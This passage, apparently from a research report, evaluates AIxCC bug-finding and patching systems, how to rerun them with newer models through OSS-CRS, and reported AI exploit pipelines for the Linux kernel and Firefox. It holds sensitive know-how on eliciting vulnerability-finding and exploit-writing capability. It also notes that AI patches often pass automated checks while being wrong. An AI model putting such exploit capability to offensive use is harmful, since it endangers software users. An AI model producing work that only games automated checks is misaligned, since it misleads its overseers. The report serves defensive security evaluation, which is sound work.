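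Buttercup finished second, ahead of RoboDuck, because its submissions were more accurate. DARPA multiplied each challenge score by 1 − (1 − r)⁴, where r is the share of submissions that were accurate. The penalty is negligible at 90% accuracy, about 6% at 50% and 13% at 40%. RoboDuck lost 16.3 points to it and finished 8.7 points behind Buttercup. Without the penalty, RoboDuck would have finished about seven points ahead. Only 32% of its patches counted as correct, compared with 79% of Buttercup's and 84% of Atlantis's. FuzzingBrain did even worse, at 23%. Sheng and colleagues later traced much of FuzzingBrain's low rate to a missing parameter in one function call, which silently crashed the patch-checking code, so the system submitted many patches without testing them against known PoVs.

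Other failures had similarly ordinary causes. Wireshark has 47 fuzz targets of about 455 megabytes each, which filled the disks or memory of some machines. One systemd bug appeared only when the program ran the same input twice, so systems that checked each PoV only once discarded valid ones. Detecting an integer overflow in the video decoder dav1d required a particular sanitizer, and only Buttercup found the bug. FuzzingBrain had switched that sanitizer off for every project to save money.

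Practice rounds had exposed some of these problems before the final. Buttercup crashed in the second round after three of 18 challenges because a filename was too long. Atlantis skipped patching for any file with "fuzz" in its path, and Team Atlanta noticed in a last integration test that the organisers had put "ossfuzz" in the project names. None of the projects in the final had such a name, but the team still lists robustness as its first lesson. Atlantis gives each challenge its own manager and machines, so a failure on one doesn't stop the others.

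Kim and colleagues see a clear correlation between spending and performance, but seven teams provide only weak evidence, and some of the causation may run the other way, since a system that crashes on the fourth day also stops spending. Trail of Bits (2025) calculated that RoboDuck had the lowest cost per point, at $151 for models and computing, compared with $263 for Atlantis. Five of the seven teams used less than a quarter of their model credits, so the budget did not limit their scores. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a system using only basic fuzzing and patching would have finished in the top three if it had run reliably throughout.

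### What a stronger model could fix

A stronger model should help most with judging bug reports, writing triggering inputs and writing patches. No system found two vulnerabilities in curl, a program for transferring data, that required the input to pass through encryption or similar calculations. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to repeated errors by the models. Patching could also improve, especially for infinite loops, where the program never crashes at a particular line and the model has little information to work from. How much a system gains depends on its design. In RoboDuck or FuzzingBrain, a better model could improve the whole search. In BugBuster, it could only write better seeds and patches, and the fuzzer would find many of the easier C vulnerabilities anyway.

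The same model could not fix a full disk, a disabled sanitizer or a broken submission script, because ordinary code controls all of these and none of them appear in the model's input. Fixed time limits cause similar failures. Atlantis allowed 30 minutes to patch each vulnerability, and Wireshark takes nearly eight minutes to build even on a 128-core machine. One of Atlantis's patching agents could fix a particular Wireshark bug in the lab, but in the final the builds used up most of the time. An evaluator who runs one challenge at a time and restarts the system after a crash would avoid many of these failures, and could score higher than the team did in 2025 with the same model.

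The model can work around some faults in the system. While RoboDuck was working on the FreeRDP overflow, the agent that answered questions about the code repeatedly returned nothing, and the main agent got around this by asking simpler questions. Theori warns that success is therefore not enough to show that an agent is working properly. A stronger model may be better at working around such faults, so an evaluator should check the logs for them even when the score is high.

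## What does it take to run a released system with a newer model?

To test a newer model in a released system, an evaluator first has to get the system running, which is often harder than changing the model. Chin and colleagues read the seven codebases and found that every team had built its own infrastructure, designed it for a cloud environment that no longer exists, and joined the parts so tightly that users can't separate them. They built OSS-CRS to remove these barriers. In principle, it also lets an evaluator change the model by editing one configuration file.

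### Three barriers in the released code

Each team separately worked out how to start many programs, pass data between them, limit spending on models, and rebuild a project to test a patch. Five of the seven teams used LiteLLM, an open-source proxy that lets a program call many providers' models in the same way. But the code around the proxy differs between teams, so an evaluator who has learned to change the model in one system has to learn how again for the next.

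Atlantis, for example, depends heavily on the contest's Azure cloud. It needs more than 20 virtual machines and 42 TiB of storage (about 46 terabytes), and it calls Azure's software to add or remove machines during a run. Publishing the code did not help users who lacked that environment.

The standalone versions of Buttercup, RoboDuck and FuzzingBrain avoid this problem. According to Trail of Bits, the standalone Buttercup needs at least eight processor cores, 16 GB of memory, 100 GB of disk space and an API key from one model provider. It takes less than ten minutes to find and patch a vulnerability planted in a sample project. An evaluator who needs only one system could use its standalone version. Comparing several on the same machine is harder, because they would compete for processors and memory and track their spending separately.

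The tight coupling makes it hard to tell which part of a system a newer model improves. To measure patching alone, for example, an evaluator would give the same crashes to the same patcher with two different models, but the released systems don't have the interfaces for this.

### How OSS-CRS runs a system

OSS-CRS does not look for bugs itself. It runs other systems on an ordinary machine using Docker, which packages a program and everything it needs into an isolated container. The user supplies a project in the OSS-Fuzz format and a configuration file that names the systems to run, then enters three commands. For the TIMG library, they might be:

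```
oss-crs prepare      --compose-file timg.yaml
oss-crs build-target --compose-file timg.yaml --fuzz-proj-path projects/timg
oss-crs run          --compose-file timg.yaml --fuzz-proj-path projects/timg \
                     --target-harness read_comment_fuzzer --timeout 3600
```

The `prepare` command downloads the system and builds its containers. These hold the fuzzers, agents and other tools but nothing specific to TIMG, so the user can reuse them for other projects. The `build-target` command compiles TIMG in each way the system requires, for example once with AddressSanitizer and once with code that records which lines an input reaches. The `run` command starts the search and, in this example, stops it after an hour. The `--target-harness` option specifies the fuzz target.

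The user can also supply a code change for a delta scan, or PoVs, seeds and bug reports from an earlier run, using the options given in OpenSSF's *CRS Development Guide*. An evaluator can therefore save a set of crashes and give them to a patcher twice, with a different model each time.

Each container includes libCRS, a library that does what the contest's servers did. When a fuzzer crashes TIMG, the system uses libCRS to submit the PoV. A patcher uses it to fetch the PoV, rebuild TIMG with a proposed patch, run the PoV again and run the project's tests. OSS-CRS copies the systems' findings into a shared folder that all of them can read, so a user can combine one team's fuzzer with another team's patcher without the two contacting each other directly.

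A patch that passes these checks may still be wrong. If a project has no test script, the test command skips the tests and returns a success code. Diecks (2026), in *From AIxCC to OpenSSF*, reports that the OSS-CRS team reviewed 630 AI-generated patches by hand and found that 20–40% were wrong despite passing every automated check. An evaluator comparing two models on patching would need to review at least a sample of each model's patches by hand, since a newer model might only be better at passing the checks.

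All model calls go through a single LiteLLM proxy. OSS-CRS gives each system its own key at the start of a run, so the proxy can record which models each system called, how many tokens it used and how much the calls cost. The user can set a dollar budget for each system, and the proxy rejects further calls once the system has spent it. According to OpenSSF's *CRS Compose Configuration*, OSS-CRS doesn't cap spending for a system with no budget in the file, so an evaluator should set a budget before an overnight run.

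### Changing the model in one file

The systems request models by name. Atlantis-Multilang, the part of Atlantis that handles both C and Java, lists nine names in its manifest, the file that describes what it needs. They include o4-mini, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The proxy has its own configuration file, which matches each requested name to the model that will answer. OpenSSF's *LLM Configuration Reference* sets out the format. To replace Claude Sonnet 4 with the later Claude Opus 4.6, a user would edit one entry:

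```yaml
model_list:
  - model_name: claude-sonnet-4-20250514   # the name Atlantis requests
    litellm_params:
      model: anthropic/claude-opus-4-6     # the model that answers
      api_key: os.environ/ANTHROPIC_API_KEY
```

Before the edit, the `model` line contained `anthropic/claude-sonnet-4-20250514`. Afterwards, Atlantis still requests Claude Sonnet 4, but the proxy sends the request to Opus 4.6, with no change to Atlantis's code. In May 2026, OpenSSF (2026) described an interactive setup command that guides the user through editing the example files.

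This edit remaps only one of the nine model names. The other eight still point to the old models, so the score would reflect a mix of old and new models. To measure the new model alone, the evaluator has to map all nine names to it. To measure its effect on one task, the evaluator would first have to find out which steps use which name, because several steps may share a name.

The same method works for an open-weight model on the user's own server. OpenSSF's *LLM Providers Through LiteLLM Proxy* gives an example that sends requests for Claude Opus 4.5 to Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters. The page also describes a small test system that sends a message through the proxy and prints the reply, so the user can check the connection before paying for a long run.

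OSS-CRS normally checks before launch that the proxy's list contains every model name the system needs. OpenSSF's *CRS Configuration File Reference* explains that the manifest's list is for this check and does not limit which models the system may call. The check does not test whether the model behind a name can do the work, so the Qwen example would pass. An evaluator who publishes a score should therefore report the full mapping of names to models, along with the system's name and version.

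### What the ports include

Someone must adapt a released system before OSS-CRS can run it. Chin and colleagues started with three bug-finding parts of Atlantis because Atlantis had won the contest and could not run locally.

| Component | Languages | Porting effort | What they left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis-Multilang | C, C++ and Java | About 3 person-days | Concolic execution |
| Atlantis-C | C and C++ | More than 4 person-days | Backup fuzzers and the fuzz-target scheduler |
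| Atlantis-Java | Java | About 1 person-day | Concolic execution |

Concolic execution is symbolic execution guided by a real run of the program. It caused compatibility problems on some projects, and the team expected to lose little by removing it because it had contributed only 1.7% of Atlantis's results in the contest. The fuzzers, the model-driven agents and the main analysis code stayed almost unchanged.

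Most of the work was on how Atlantis connects to the software around it. The team wrote the manifests, replaced calls to the contest's servers with libCRS commands, and reorganised how each component builds a project. Code that assumed particular tool versions or folder layouts often broke on new projects. Atlantis-C took longest because it depended most on the contest's build process. These figures come from members of Team Atlanta, who already knew the system, so an outsider would probably need longer.

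The ported system can run on much less hardware than the original. Georgia Tech (2026) describes the Atlantis port as compatible with laptops, and one example configuration gives Atlantis-Multilang five processor cores and 16 GB of memory. Because computing power is part of the elicitation harness, this setup probably would not match the score of a system that used more than 20 virtual machines, even with the same models.

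By the time of a security workshop in August, Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ported components from every finalist, though not always the whole system. OpenSSF's registry, the catalogue of systems that OSS-CRS can run, has 39 entries. Buttercup and Lacrosse each contribute a seed generator, BugBuster contributes two bug-finding components, and Artiphishell contributes seven. RoboDuck and FuzzingBrain each have a bug-finding entry under their own name. Buttercup's patcher has no entry yet, but OpenSSF's *CRS Registry* lists it as planned. An evaluator who reports a score for "Buttercup in OSS-CRS" might therefore have tested only its seed generator.

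The registry also includes plain coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex, for both finding and fixing bugs. An evaluator can run them on the same projects and with the same budgets as the contest systems, and OpenSSF's *CRSBench* automates such comparisons.

A registry entry can point to a branch of a repository, and the code on a branch may change between two runs. For a before-and-after comparison, the evaluator should give an exact commit in the configuration file instead of a branch, because otherwise h might change along with m. Chin and colleagues archived a copy of OSS-CRS and their Atlantis configurations in May 2026, which gives evaluators a fixed version to start from.

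### The bug-finding runs

To show that the port worked, Chin and colleagues ran Atlantis on eight OSS-Fuzz projects, ranging from 3,000 to 1.96 million lines of code. The projects included databases, parsers, network servers and cryptographic libraries. Some were new to OSS-Fuzz, while others had been fuzzed for years. The team says it did not choose them based on how many bugs it expected to find.

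Each project got 24 hours, 16 processor cores, 64 GB of memory and a $50 model budget. Atlantis used a mixture of Claude models and GPT-4o. In the final, it had spent an average of about $550 on models for each challenge project. The March 2026 preprint reports 10 previously unknown bugs, three of high severity. Most were memory errors in C code, but they also included mistakes in converting numbers and checking the structure of data. By then, maintainers had fixed three, confirmed one and not yet responded to the other six.

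The preprint doesn't make clear which system wrote the patches. It credits them to Atlantis, but the only patching system among the ports it lists is a new one built around Claude Code. The difference would matter to anyone using these runs to judge how well Atlantis patches bugs with a given model.

The workshop version reports only seven bugs, one of high severity, in six projects, and its abstract doesn't explain the lower count. Six of the original reports were still unanswered in March, so maintainers may have rejected some or judged them less serious, but this is a guess. Diecks gives an April figure of 25 vulnerabilities in 16 projects, including PHP and memcached, for Team Atlanta's work with OSS-CRS generally. That count covers more projects, so it doesn't show whether the original ten bugs were confirmed.

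Whichever count is right, Atlantis can find new bugs without its original cloud. The runs don't show what effect newer models would have, because the team did not repeat them with a different set of models. GPT-4o was already old by the final. The preprint also has no fuzzer-only run on the same eight projects, so fuzzing alone might have found some of the bugs.

### Is the swap only a configuration change?

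Chin and colleagues write that changing providers requires changing a system's configuration but not its code. This redirects the system's requests, but the rest of the system is still designed for a 2025 model. They also warn that different models or versions of a provider's interface could change the findings. OpenSSF documents one way a swap can fail, and the systems' designs suggest several others.

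The documented failure concerns temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's replies are. Many programs send a temperature with every request, but newer models such as GPT-5 no longer accept it. If a user maps the name GPT-4o to GPT-5, the provider may therefore reject the calls, and OpenSSF warns that this can happen silently. In a system with its own fuzzers, the fuzzers could keep finding bugs without the model, and the evaluator might blame the low score on a weak model. The evaluator could detect the problem by checking the proxy's records for successful calls and token use.

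According to Theori's documentation, RoboDuck's filter for bug reports needs token probabilities. If the new model's provider doesn't reveal them, an alias won't be enough, and the evaluator would have to keep an older model for the filter or rewrite that step. The evaluator should publish this choice with the result, because keeping an older model means the score is for two models, and rewriting the step changes the elicitation harness.

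Prompts are another likely problem, though no one has documented a failure in an OSS-CRS swap. For example, a newer model might make good use of a longer conversation, but RoboDuck would still prompt its agents to finish at the length that suited the 2025 models. If h is the original system and h′ is a version with prompts revised for the new model, then S(h, new) − S(h, old) measures the effect of the swap alone. S(h′, new) may better estimate what the new model can do, but the difference between it and S(h, old) combines the effects of changing the model and changing the prompts.

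Fixed time limits could penalise a model that thinks for longer. FuzzingBrain's simplest strategy has 30 minutes for up to 25 attempts, an average of 72 seconds each, including the time to run the program. If a new model took four minutes to reply, the strategy would make at most seven attempts. The `--timeout` option in OSS-CRS sets the length of the whole run and doesn't change a system's internal limits. The evaluator can change these limits through the configuration file in some systems, such as the Claude Code patcher, but would have to edit the code in others.

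The limit on spending has a similar effect when prices change. Suppose the old model costs $3 per million tokens and the new one costs $10 (these prices are invented, and real providers charge different rates for input and output). A $50 budget buys about 16.7 million tokens from the old model and 5 million from the new one. The new model could find fewer bugs only because the budget ran out sooner. Equal budgets are a fair test of what an attacker or defender could achieve for $50. To compare the models' abilities, the evaluator would also want a run that gives both models the same number of tokens, or enough that neither runs out.

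Mapping every name to one expensive model makes this worse, because the systems use cheap models for repetitive work. In Theori's FreeRDP example, judging one bug report cost RoboDuck $0.004. Judging 20,000 reports would therefore cost $80, or $800 with a model ten times as expensive. With a $50 budget, RoboDuck would run out of money before it finished sorting the reports and might never try to trigger a bug. An evaluator could keep the cheap model for sorting and use the new one for the harder steps, provided that the system uses different model names for the two jobs.

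Using a single model also removes variety. FuzzingBrain and RoboDuck both try several models on the same task. If all the model names point to the same model, later attempts are more likely to repeat earlier mistakes. The score then measures one model, as the evaluator intended, but it could understate what someone with access to several models could do.

Finally, a newer model might refuse the work. These systems prompt models to write inputs that crash real programs, and providers' safeguards against cyber misuse may block such requests. Chin and colleagues do not discuss refusals, so we can only infer how the ported systems handle them. FuzzingBrain expects a Python script in each reply, so it would probably count a refusal as a failed attempt and retry until it reached its limit. The proxy would record refusals and their costs like any other calls, so the evaluator would have to read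 the replies in the agents' own logs to tell whether a model had refused or had failed to find the bug.

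## How much do results improve when a newer model is put in?

To measure the effect of a newer model, an evaluator would run one released system with its 2025 models, then replace only the models with 2026 ones and run it again. Both runs would need the same budget and targets, and the targets would need to contain vulnerabilities that neither set of models could have seen in training. The evaluator would also repeat each run several times, because a model can find a bug in one run and miss it in the next.

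It is unclear whether anyone has published an experiment that puts a newer model into one of these systems and measures the change in results. Neither of the FuzzingBrain team's two papers contains one, and Chin and colleagues ran their port of Atlantis with only one set of models. The nearest evidence comes from a leaderboard that the FuzzingBrain team built around its system, a later rewrite of that system, and tests that AI developers ran on their own pipelines.

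### What a clean comparison would show

Suppose a system's fuzzers find 15 vulnerabilities without any model, and the whole system finds 20 with its old models and 26 with new ones. The total rises by 30%, but the number found beyond what the fuzzers find alone more than doubles, from 5 to 11. An evaluator who skipped the fuzzer-only run would miss how much the models had improved, especially in a system like BugBuster that relies mainly on fuzzing.

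The gain of six could also be luck. For example, the new models might have found nine vulnerabilities that the old ones missed, and missed three that the old ones found. If the two sets of models were equally good, a split at least as uneven as nine to three would happen about 15% of the time. One pair of runs on 40 vulnerabilities is therefore not enough to measure a gain of this size reliably.

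Models can also differ greatly in which bugs they find. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a test in which the security vendor Echo ran Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 in the same framework on the same code. After Echo removed duplicates and false positives, 121 potential issues remained. Of these, 100 were found by only one model, 20 by two models, and one by all three. Some of this difference may be chance, since two runs of the same model can disagree. But a newer model could find more bugs in total and still miss some that the old one found, so an evaluator should compare the lists of bugs as well as the totals.

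### The FuzzingBrain leaderboard

The FuzzingBrain Leaderboard has nearly the right design. Sheng and colleagues built it in 2025 from 36 challenges, 16 in C and 20 in Java, taken from the three practice rounds before the final. FuzzingBrain normally switches between models from several companies, but each leaderboard entry uses one model to write all the PoVs and patches. The difference between two entries' scores is therefore S(h, m₂) − S(h, m₁), where h is FuzzingBrain.

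The team simplified the task to make the runs affordable and repeatable. FuzzingBrain runs on one virtual machine instead of about 100, receives the fuzz target that can trigger the vulnerability, and uses precomputed static-analysis results. Each run lasts at most an hour, including patching, so a slow model may find a bug but have little time left to fix it.

Supplying the fuzz target makes a large difference. In one practice round, the team used up its OpenAI credits and later found it had spent much of the money on fuzz targets that could not reach the vulnerable code, so no model could have succeeded with them. By supplying the target, the leaderboard avoids this waste and tests the model more directly, but it is a poor guide to how the full system would perform on a new project.

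A PoV earns two points and a patch six, as in the contest's basic scoring. Because patches earn more, the total score can be a misleading measure of a model's potential for misuse. For example, a model that triggers 20 vulnerabilities and patches five would score 70, while one that triggers 12 and patches ten would score 84. The first model would be more useful to an attacker despite its lower score.

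The 2025 paper gives no scores but refers readers to a live web page that the team planned to maintain regularly. FuzzingBrain's announcement also advertises real-time rankings, on about 40 challenges. It is unclear whether the team still updates the rankings. The team's 2026 paper does not mention the leaderboard and uses challenges from the final instead. Anyone citing a ranking should check when the team ran each model and whether FuzzingBrain changed between runs. A newer model may also have seen the challenges in training.

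### FuzzingBrain V2

The team's later system, FuzzingBrain V2, found 36 of the final's 40 C vulnerabilities, more than any finalist had. In *FuzzingBrain V2*, Sheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared the system with six of the finalists and with Claude Code, a plain coding agent. The table gives the main results and the conditions behind them.

| System | Found (of 40) | Models | Fuzz target and sanitizer | Conditions |
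|---|---|---|---|---|
| FuzzingBrain V2 | 36 | Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 | Correct pair supplied | 2 hours and $150 per delta scan, 4 hours and $400 per full scan |
| Atlantis | 29 | Mixture from 2025 | System had to search | AIxCC final |
| Claude Code | 26 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Correct pair supplied | Up to 2 hours per challenge, with a person guiding it |
| Original FuzzingBrain | 14 | Mixture from 2025 | System had to search | AIxCC final |

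FuzzingBrain V2 found more than two and a half times as many vulnerabilities as the original, but the team had rewritten the system as well as using newer models. In a full scan, one agent now divides the code into features, such as reading one type of image data, and a second examines the functions one at a time. The second agent records each possible bug as a "suspicious point", a short description of the fault and how the program reaches it. In the TIMG library, for example, the fault might be that `read_comment` copies `n` bytes without checking that they fit. A third agent tries to rule out false alarms, and a fourth writes inputs to trigger the remaining bugs. As in the original system, a fuzzer then alters the inputs that fail.

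This process produced 1,277 suspicious points across the 40 challenges, or 1,030 after the system merged duplicates. The checking agent kept 96, which covered 35 of the 36 vulnerabilities that V2 eventually triggered. It wrongly rejected the other one, but the system also makes seeds from rejected points, and one of those seeds led to the bug.

The team tested the new design by removing parts of it while keeping the same models. Without the tools that run the program and trace where an input goes, V2 found 28 vulnerabilities instead of 36. Without the fuzzer that works on individual suspicious points, it found 19. Removing a part lowered the score by as much as 17, more than twice V2's lead over Atlantis, so the new design could account for the whole lead. The 2025 models might also have been less able to use the new tools.

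Tracing tools helped V2 trigger a bug that occurs only when the program reads a leap second, a time with 60 in the seconds place. An earlier check rejects most such times but accepts certain historical leap seconds. V2's first attempts failed, and a trace showed that they had never reached the faulty function. The agent then tried different historical leap seconds until one worked. Success depended on both the system's tracing tools and the newer model's ability to understand the trace.

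V2 also had the advantage of being given the correct fuzz target and sanitizer. Wireshark has 47 fuzz targets and three sanitizers, so there are up to 141 combinations to search. At V2's limit of $400 per full scan, searching them all could cost up to $56,400, more than each finalist's model budget for the whole contest.

V2 ran with the sanitizer that the team had switched off in the final, and it found the dav1d overflow in 48 minutes for $29. The 2025 models might also have found it with the sanitizer on.

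Breakdowns during the final also lowered the finalists' scores. The original FuzzingBrain stopped submitting partway through, so its score of 14 greatly understates what it could have found with its 2025 models. V2 found all 12 Wireshark vulnerabilities, six of them in less than 30 seconds each, but Sheng and colleagues attribute most of the finalists' failures there to trouble building the project.

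When the team classed 12 of the challenges as hard, it left out most of the bugs that finalists had missed because of build failures. V2 found nine of the 12 and Atlantis found five. On the other 28 challenges, V2 found 27 and Atlantis found 24. Singling out the hard challenges makes the finalists look worse, though, because most finalists had missed those bugs. V2's result also depended heavily on the system around the model, since it found only one of the 12 without the tracing tools.

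Claude Code is a better comparison in one respect, because it used a model of the same generation as V2's and received the same fuzz target and sanitizer. But a person guided it, and the comparison changes the elicitation harness rather than the model. Claude Code also led the original FuzzingBrain, 26 to 14, but almost everything differed between those two systems.

The team could isolate the model's effect by running V2 with the 2025 models, or the original system with Claude Opus 4.5 and the correct fuzz targets. The paper doesn't give full results for either. It does plot the original system's progress in failed attempts at two hard challenges, which suggests that the team reran it on them, but it doesn't name the models used.

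The team also had the final's challenges available while developing V2, and the paper mentions no separate set for tuning. V2's search for new bugs avoids that problem. With a budget of about $200 per project, it found 41 previously unknown vulnerabilities in 19 projects. Maintainers had confirmed 26 and fixed 23 when the team submitted the paper. This is good evidence that V2 works on unfamiliar code, but it doesn't show how much the newer models helped, because the paper doesn't report searching the same projects with older models.

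### OpenAI's Linux kernel pipeline

OpenAI has compared two models in the same pipeline on a much larger target, the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The pipeline is not an AIxCC system, but it also finds bugs, tests them and writes patches. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published on 4 November 2026, reports that one run validated and patched 948 vulnerabilities that let an ordinary user take full control of a machine. The model calls cost $1.2 million.

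OpenNET's *948 уязвимостей в ядре Linux с подтверждёнными эксплоитами для получения прав root* (2026), a Russian-language news report, describes the stages. Agents first selected 2.8 million lines of code, about 7% of the kernel, and searched them for possible bugs. They then tested the candidates in isolated virtual machines and developed working exploits, which are programs that use a bug to benefit an attacker. The exploits had to get past the kernel's usual defences, such as random placement of its data in memory. Finally, agents wrote patches, and people checked every exploit and patch.

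Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) summarises OpenAI's announced comparison of two models in the same elicitation harness. GPT-6 Cyber reproduced 1,724 vulnerabilities and exploited 948 of them, 5.7 times as many as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which exploited 166.

This is the clearest published case of a large gain with h held fixed, but the summary omits both models' budgets and whether OpenAI repeated the runs. If the newer model had more money or time, some of the gain came from that. OpenAI might also have developed the pipeline around one of the two models.

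The accounts differ on which model produced the 948 exploits. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026) also credits GPT-6 Cyber, while OpenNET names GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Cyber. GPT-6 Cyber is more likely, since the comparison comes from OpenAI's announcement of that model, but the pipeline may have used other models for some of the work.

The comparison also mixes the effect of a newer generation with that of specialist training. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model trained to find and validate exploitable vulnerabilities, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol is not the cyber version of its generation. Bot Mutiny reports both cyber versions' scores on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can exploit a vulnerability it has been told about. GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5%, only 1.5 times GPT-5.6 Cyber's 32.1%.

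The tasks differ too, and a task with several steps can turn a moderate improvement at each step into a large one overall. Suppose a model has to find a bug, trigger it and then exploit it, with the same chance of success at each step. At 50% per step, it completes 12.5% of attempts. At 90%, it completes about 73%, or 5.8 times as many, although the success rate per step has less than doubled. This invented example shows why a ratio from the kernel pipeline may not apply to an AIxCC system, which only has to trigger the bug.

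Anthropic found an even larger improvement when it repeated an exploit-writing experiment with a newer model. Claude Opus 4.6 had found vulnerabilities in Firefox's JavaScript engine, but it turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Claude Mythos Preview produced working exploits 181 times. A test that stopped at finding the vulnerabilities would have missed most of this improvement, because Opus 4.6 had already found them. The released AIxCC systems would miss it too, because they don't write exploits.

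### How large is the effect?

A stronger model probably helps a released AIxCC system find more vulnerabilities, but the evidence does not support a specific number. V2's results don't show how much a stronger model helps, and OpenAI's 5.7-fold increase is for working exploits, so using it to predict how many more PoVs Buttercup or Atlantis would find could greatly overstate the gain.

The AIxCC challenges also limit how large a gain an evaluator could measure. Atlantis found 29 of the 40 C vulnerabilities in the final, so even a perfect model could raise that count by only 11, or 38%. FuzzingBrain V2 has four left to find, and a better model alone would not find at least one of them, because it needs several inputs working together, which V2 cannot represent. Two late-2026 models could therefore get almost the same score in V2 even if one were much better at finding bugs. To tell them apart,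 an evaluator would need harder targets, preferably with unpublished vulnerabilities.

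## With the same model, does an engineered system beat a plain coding agent?

A released system is worth repairing only if it performs better than Claude Code or Codex with the same model, so the relevant comparison is between S(engineered system, m) and S(plain coding agent, m).

In published tests, plain coding agents match or beat security-specific designs at patching, and one found most of the bugs in a large benchmark without a dedicated fuzzer. The main contrary result comes from Sheng and colleagues, who report that FuzzingBrain V2 found 36 of the final's C vulnerabilities, while Claude Code found 26. None of these tests compares a complete 2025 finalist system with a plain agent running the same model.

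### Simple tools on the final's challenges

Zhang and colleagues ran three simple tools on the final's 63 challenge vulnerabilities to see how hard each one was. The first was parallel fuzzing, in which many copies of an ordinary fuzzer share the files they discover, with no language model. It found 34 of the 63, while Atlantis, the contest's winner, found 43.

The other two, Claude Code and MultiRetrieval, were patching agents that both ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet. MultiRetrieval is one of the eight patching agents in Atlantis, and it looks up relevant code, writes a patch and tries again if the patch fails. Claude Code correctly fixed 33 vulnerabilities for $120 in model charges, and MultiRetrieval fixed 31 for $222. MultiRetrieval's specialised prompts and code search gave it no visible advantage over Claude Code. But Atlantis as a whole can try its other agents when one fails, so it might have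 done better than MultiRetrieval alone.

All three tools worked under much easier conditions than the contest systems. The fuzzer ran only on fuzz targets that could reach a vulnerability, with 16 processor cores for each target and up to six hours. A contest system had to divide its machines among as many as 55 fuzz targets in one project. The patching agents received a working PoV and the sanitizer's report for every vulnerability, including those that no finalist had triggered. Each tool also had three runs and needed only one success. The 34, 31 and 33 therefore measure how easy the challenges were, and a complete system built from these tools would probably have scored lower in the contest.

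Of the 22 vulnerabilities that the finalists found and the fuzzer missed, 14 were in Java. The fuzzer had found 30 of the 40 C vulnerabilities but only 4 of the 23 in Java, where inputs often have to follow a complicated format. Triggering one of the 22, for example, required a PDF with an embedded form. Fifteen came from delta scans, in which the code change narrows the search. Zhang and colleagues did not test a plain coding agent on the same task, and it might have found many of the 22 too.

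Two reviewers then spent two person-weeks reading the patches that had passed every automatic check. They rejected Claude Code's fixes for 20 of 53 vulnerabilities (38%) and MultiRetrieval's for 26 of 57 (46%). Some rejected patches stopped an infinite loop by arbitrarily limiting the number of repetitions. Another stopped a crash in an image library but produced the wrong colours at the edges of the picture. MultiRetrieval led 57 to 53 on the automatic checks but trailed 31 to 33 after the review, so a comparison of two elicitation harnesses can rank them in the wrong order without human review.

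The better contest systems have an advantage in accuracy. Roughly four in five of Atlantis's and Buttercup's patches were correct, as were all of Artiphishell's. Zhang and colleagues link this accuracy to the extra checks these systems ran on their patches. The comparison with the simple agents is loose, because the finalists used different models and patched only some of the vulnerabilities. Together, the finalists fixed 16 vulnerabilities that neither simple agent could, but failed to fix nine that at least one simple agent did.

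### What CRSBench tests

CRSBench, the benchmark suite for OSS-CRS, tests a plain coding agent on the harder job of finding the bugs. OpenSSF counts 315 vulnerabilities in 124 projects, though the downloadable dataset has 134 projects. About 60% are in Java and the rest are in C or C++. Some are real bugs that were already public, and people wrote the others by hand. Each comes with a PoV, a correct patch and tests of the program's normal behaviour. sslab-gatech, the account that publishes the dataset, packages the answers separately, so an evaluator can leave them off the test machine.

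Every system gets three trials per task, each with 16 processor cores, 64 GB of memory and a $30 model budget. A trial lasts up to eight hours for finding a bug and two for fixing one. To match what a real project would normally have, CRSBench also supplies sample files from earlier fuzzing and rebuilds only the parts of a project that a patch affects. The evaluation took 245,330 CPU-hours and cost $31,000, including $21,000 for models. The team had submitted a paper about the benchmark to ACM CCS, a security conference, by early May, according to OpenSSF's *Meeting Notes* (2026).

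For bug finding, the team compared each project's own fuzzer with Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6 and basic instructions. The test covered 304 of the vulnerabilities. OpenSSF's *CRSBench Results* gives the overlap between them:

| Found in at least one of three trials | Vulnerabilities |
|---|---|
| By both | 74 |
| By Claude Code only | 170 |
| By the fuzzer only | 6 |
| By neither | 54 |
| Total | 304 |

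Claude Code found 244 and the fuzzer found 80. The agent took 33 minutes on average to trigger a bug, compared with 28 for the fuzzer, and its model calls cost about $17 per trial.

The fuzzer found only 26% of the vulnerabilities in CRSBench, compared with 54% in the final. CRSBench's larger share of Java bugs explains some of the difference. If the fuzzer had found C and Java bugs at the same rates as in Zhang and colleagues' test, it would have found about 40% of the vulnerabilities in CRSBench. The rest of the difference may be because CRSBench's bugs are harder or because the earlier test gave the fuzzer 16 cores for every relevant target.

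### How much did adding a fuzzer help?

The team also built a hybrid that runs Claude Code and the fuzzer at the same time and lets them share files. It ran the hybrid only on the hardest vulnerabilities, and the hybrid found 12 of the 54 that both had missed. The results add up as follows:

- Claude Code alone: 244/304 = 80.3%
- Claude Code or the fuzzer: (244 + 6)/304 = 82.2%
- Either of them or the hybrid: (250 + 12)/304 = 86.2%

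The plain agent's elicitation gap is 5.9 percentage points if 86.2% is the best available score for Opus 4.6. That figure combines the successes of three configurations, and no single elicitation harness has achieved it. The hybrid might have missed some of the easier bugs if the team had tested it on all 304. Each vulnerability in the hard group also got more attempts than the others. Because the budget is part of h, a fair comparison would give the plain agent the same number of attempts.

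Repeated attempts clearly help. A single trial of Claude Code succeeded 62.9% of the time, while three trials together found 80.3% of the vulnerabilities. OpenSSF lists 921 trials, nine more than three per vulnerability, and does not explain the extra nine. Whether another three trials of the plain agent would have found 12 more vulnerabilities depends on why it missed them.

Suppose that some vulnerabilities are completely beyond the agent, and that it has the same chance p of finding each of the others, which make up a share q of the total. Then

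q × p = 0.629 and q × (1 − (1 − p)³) = 0.803,

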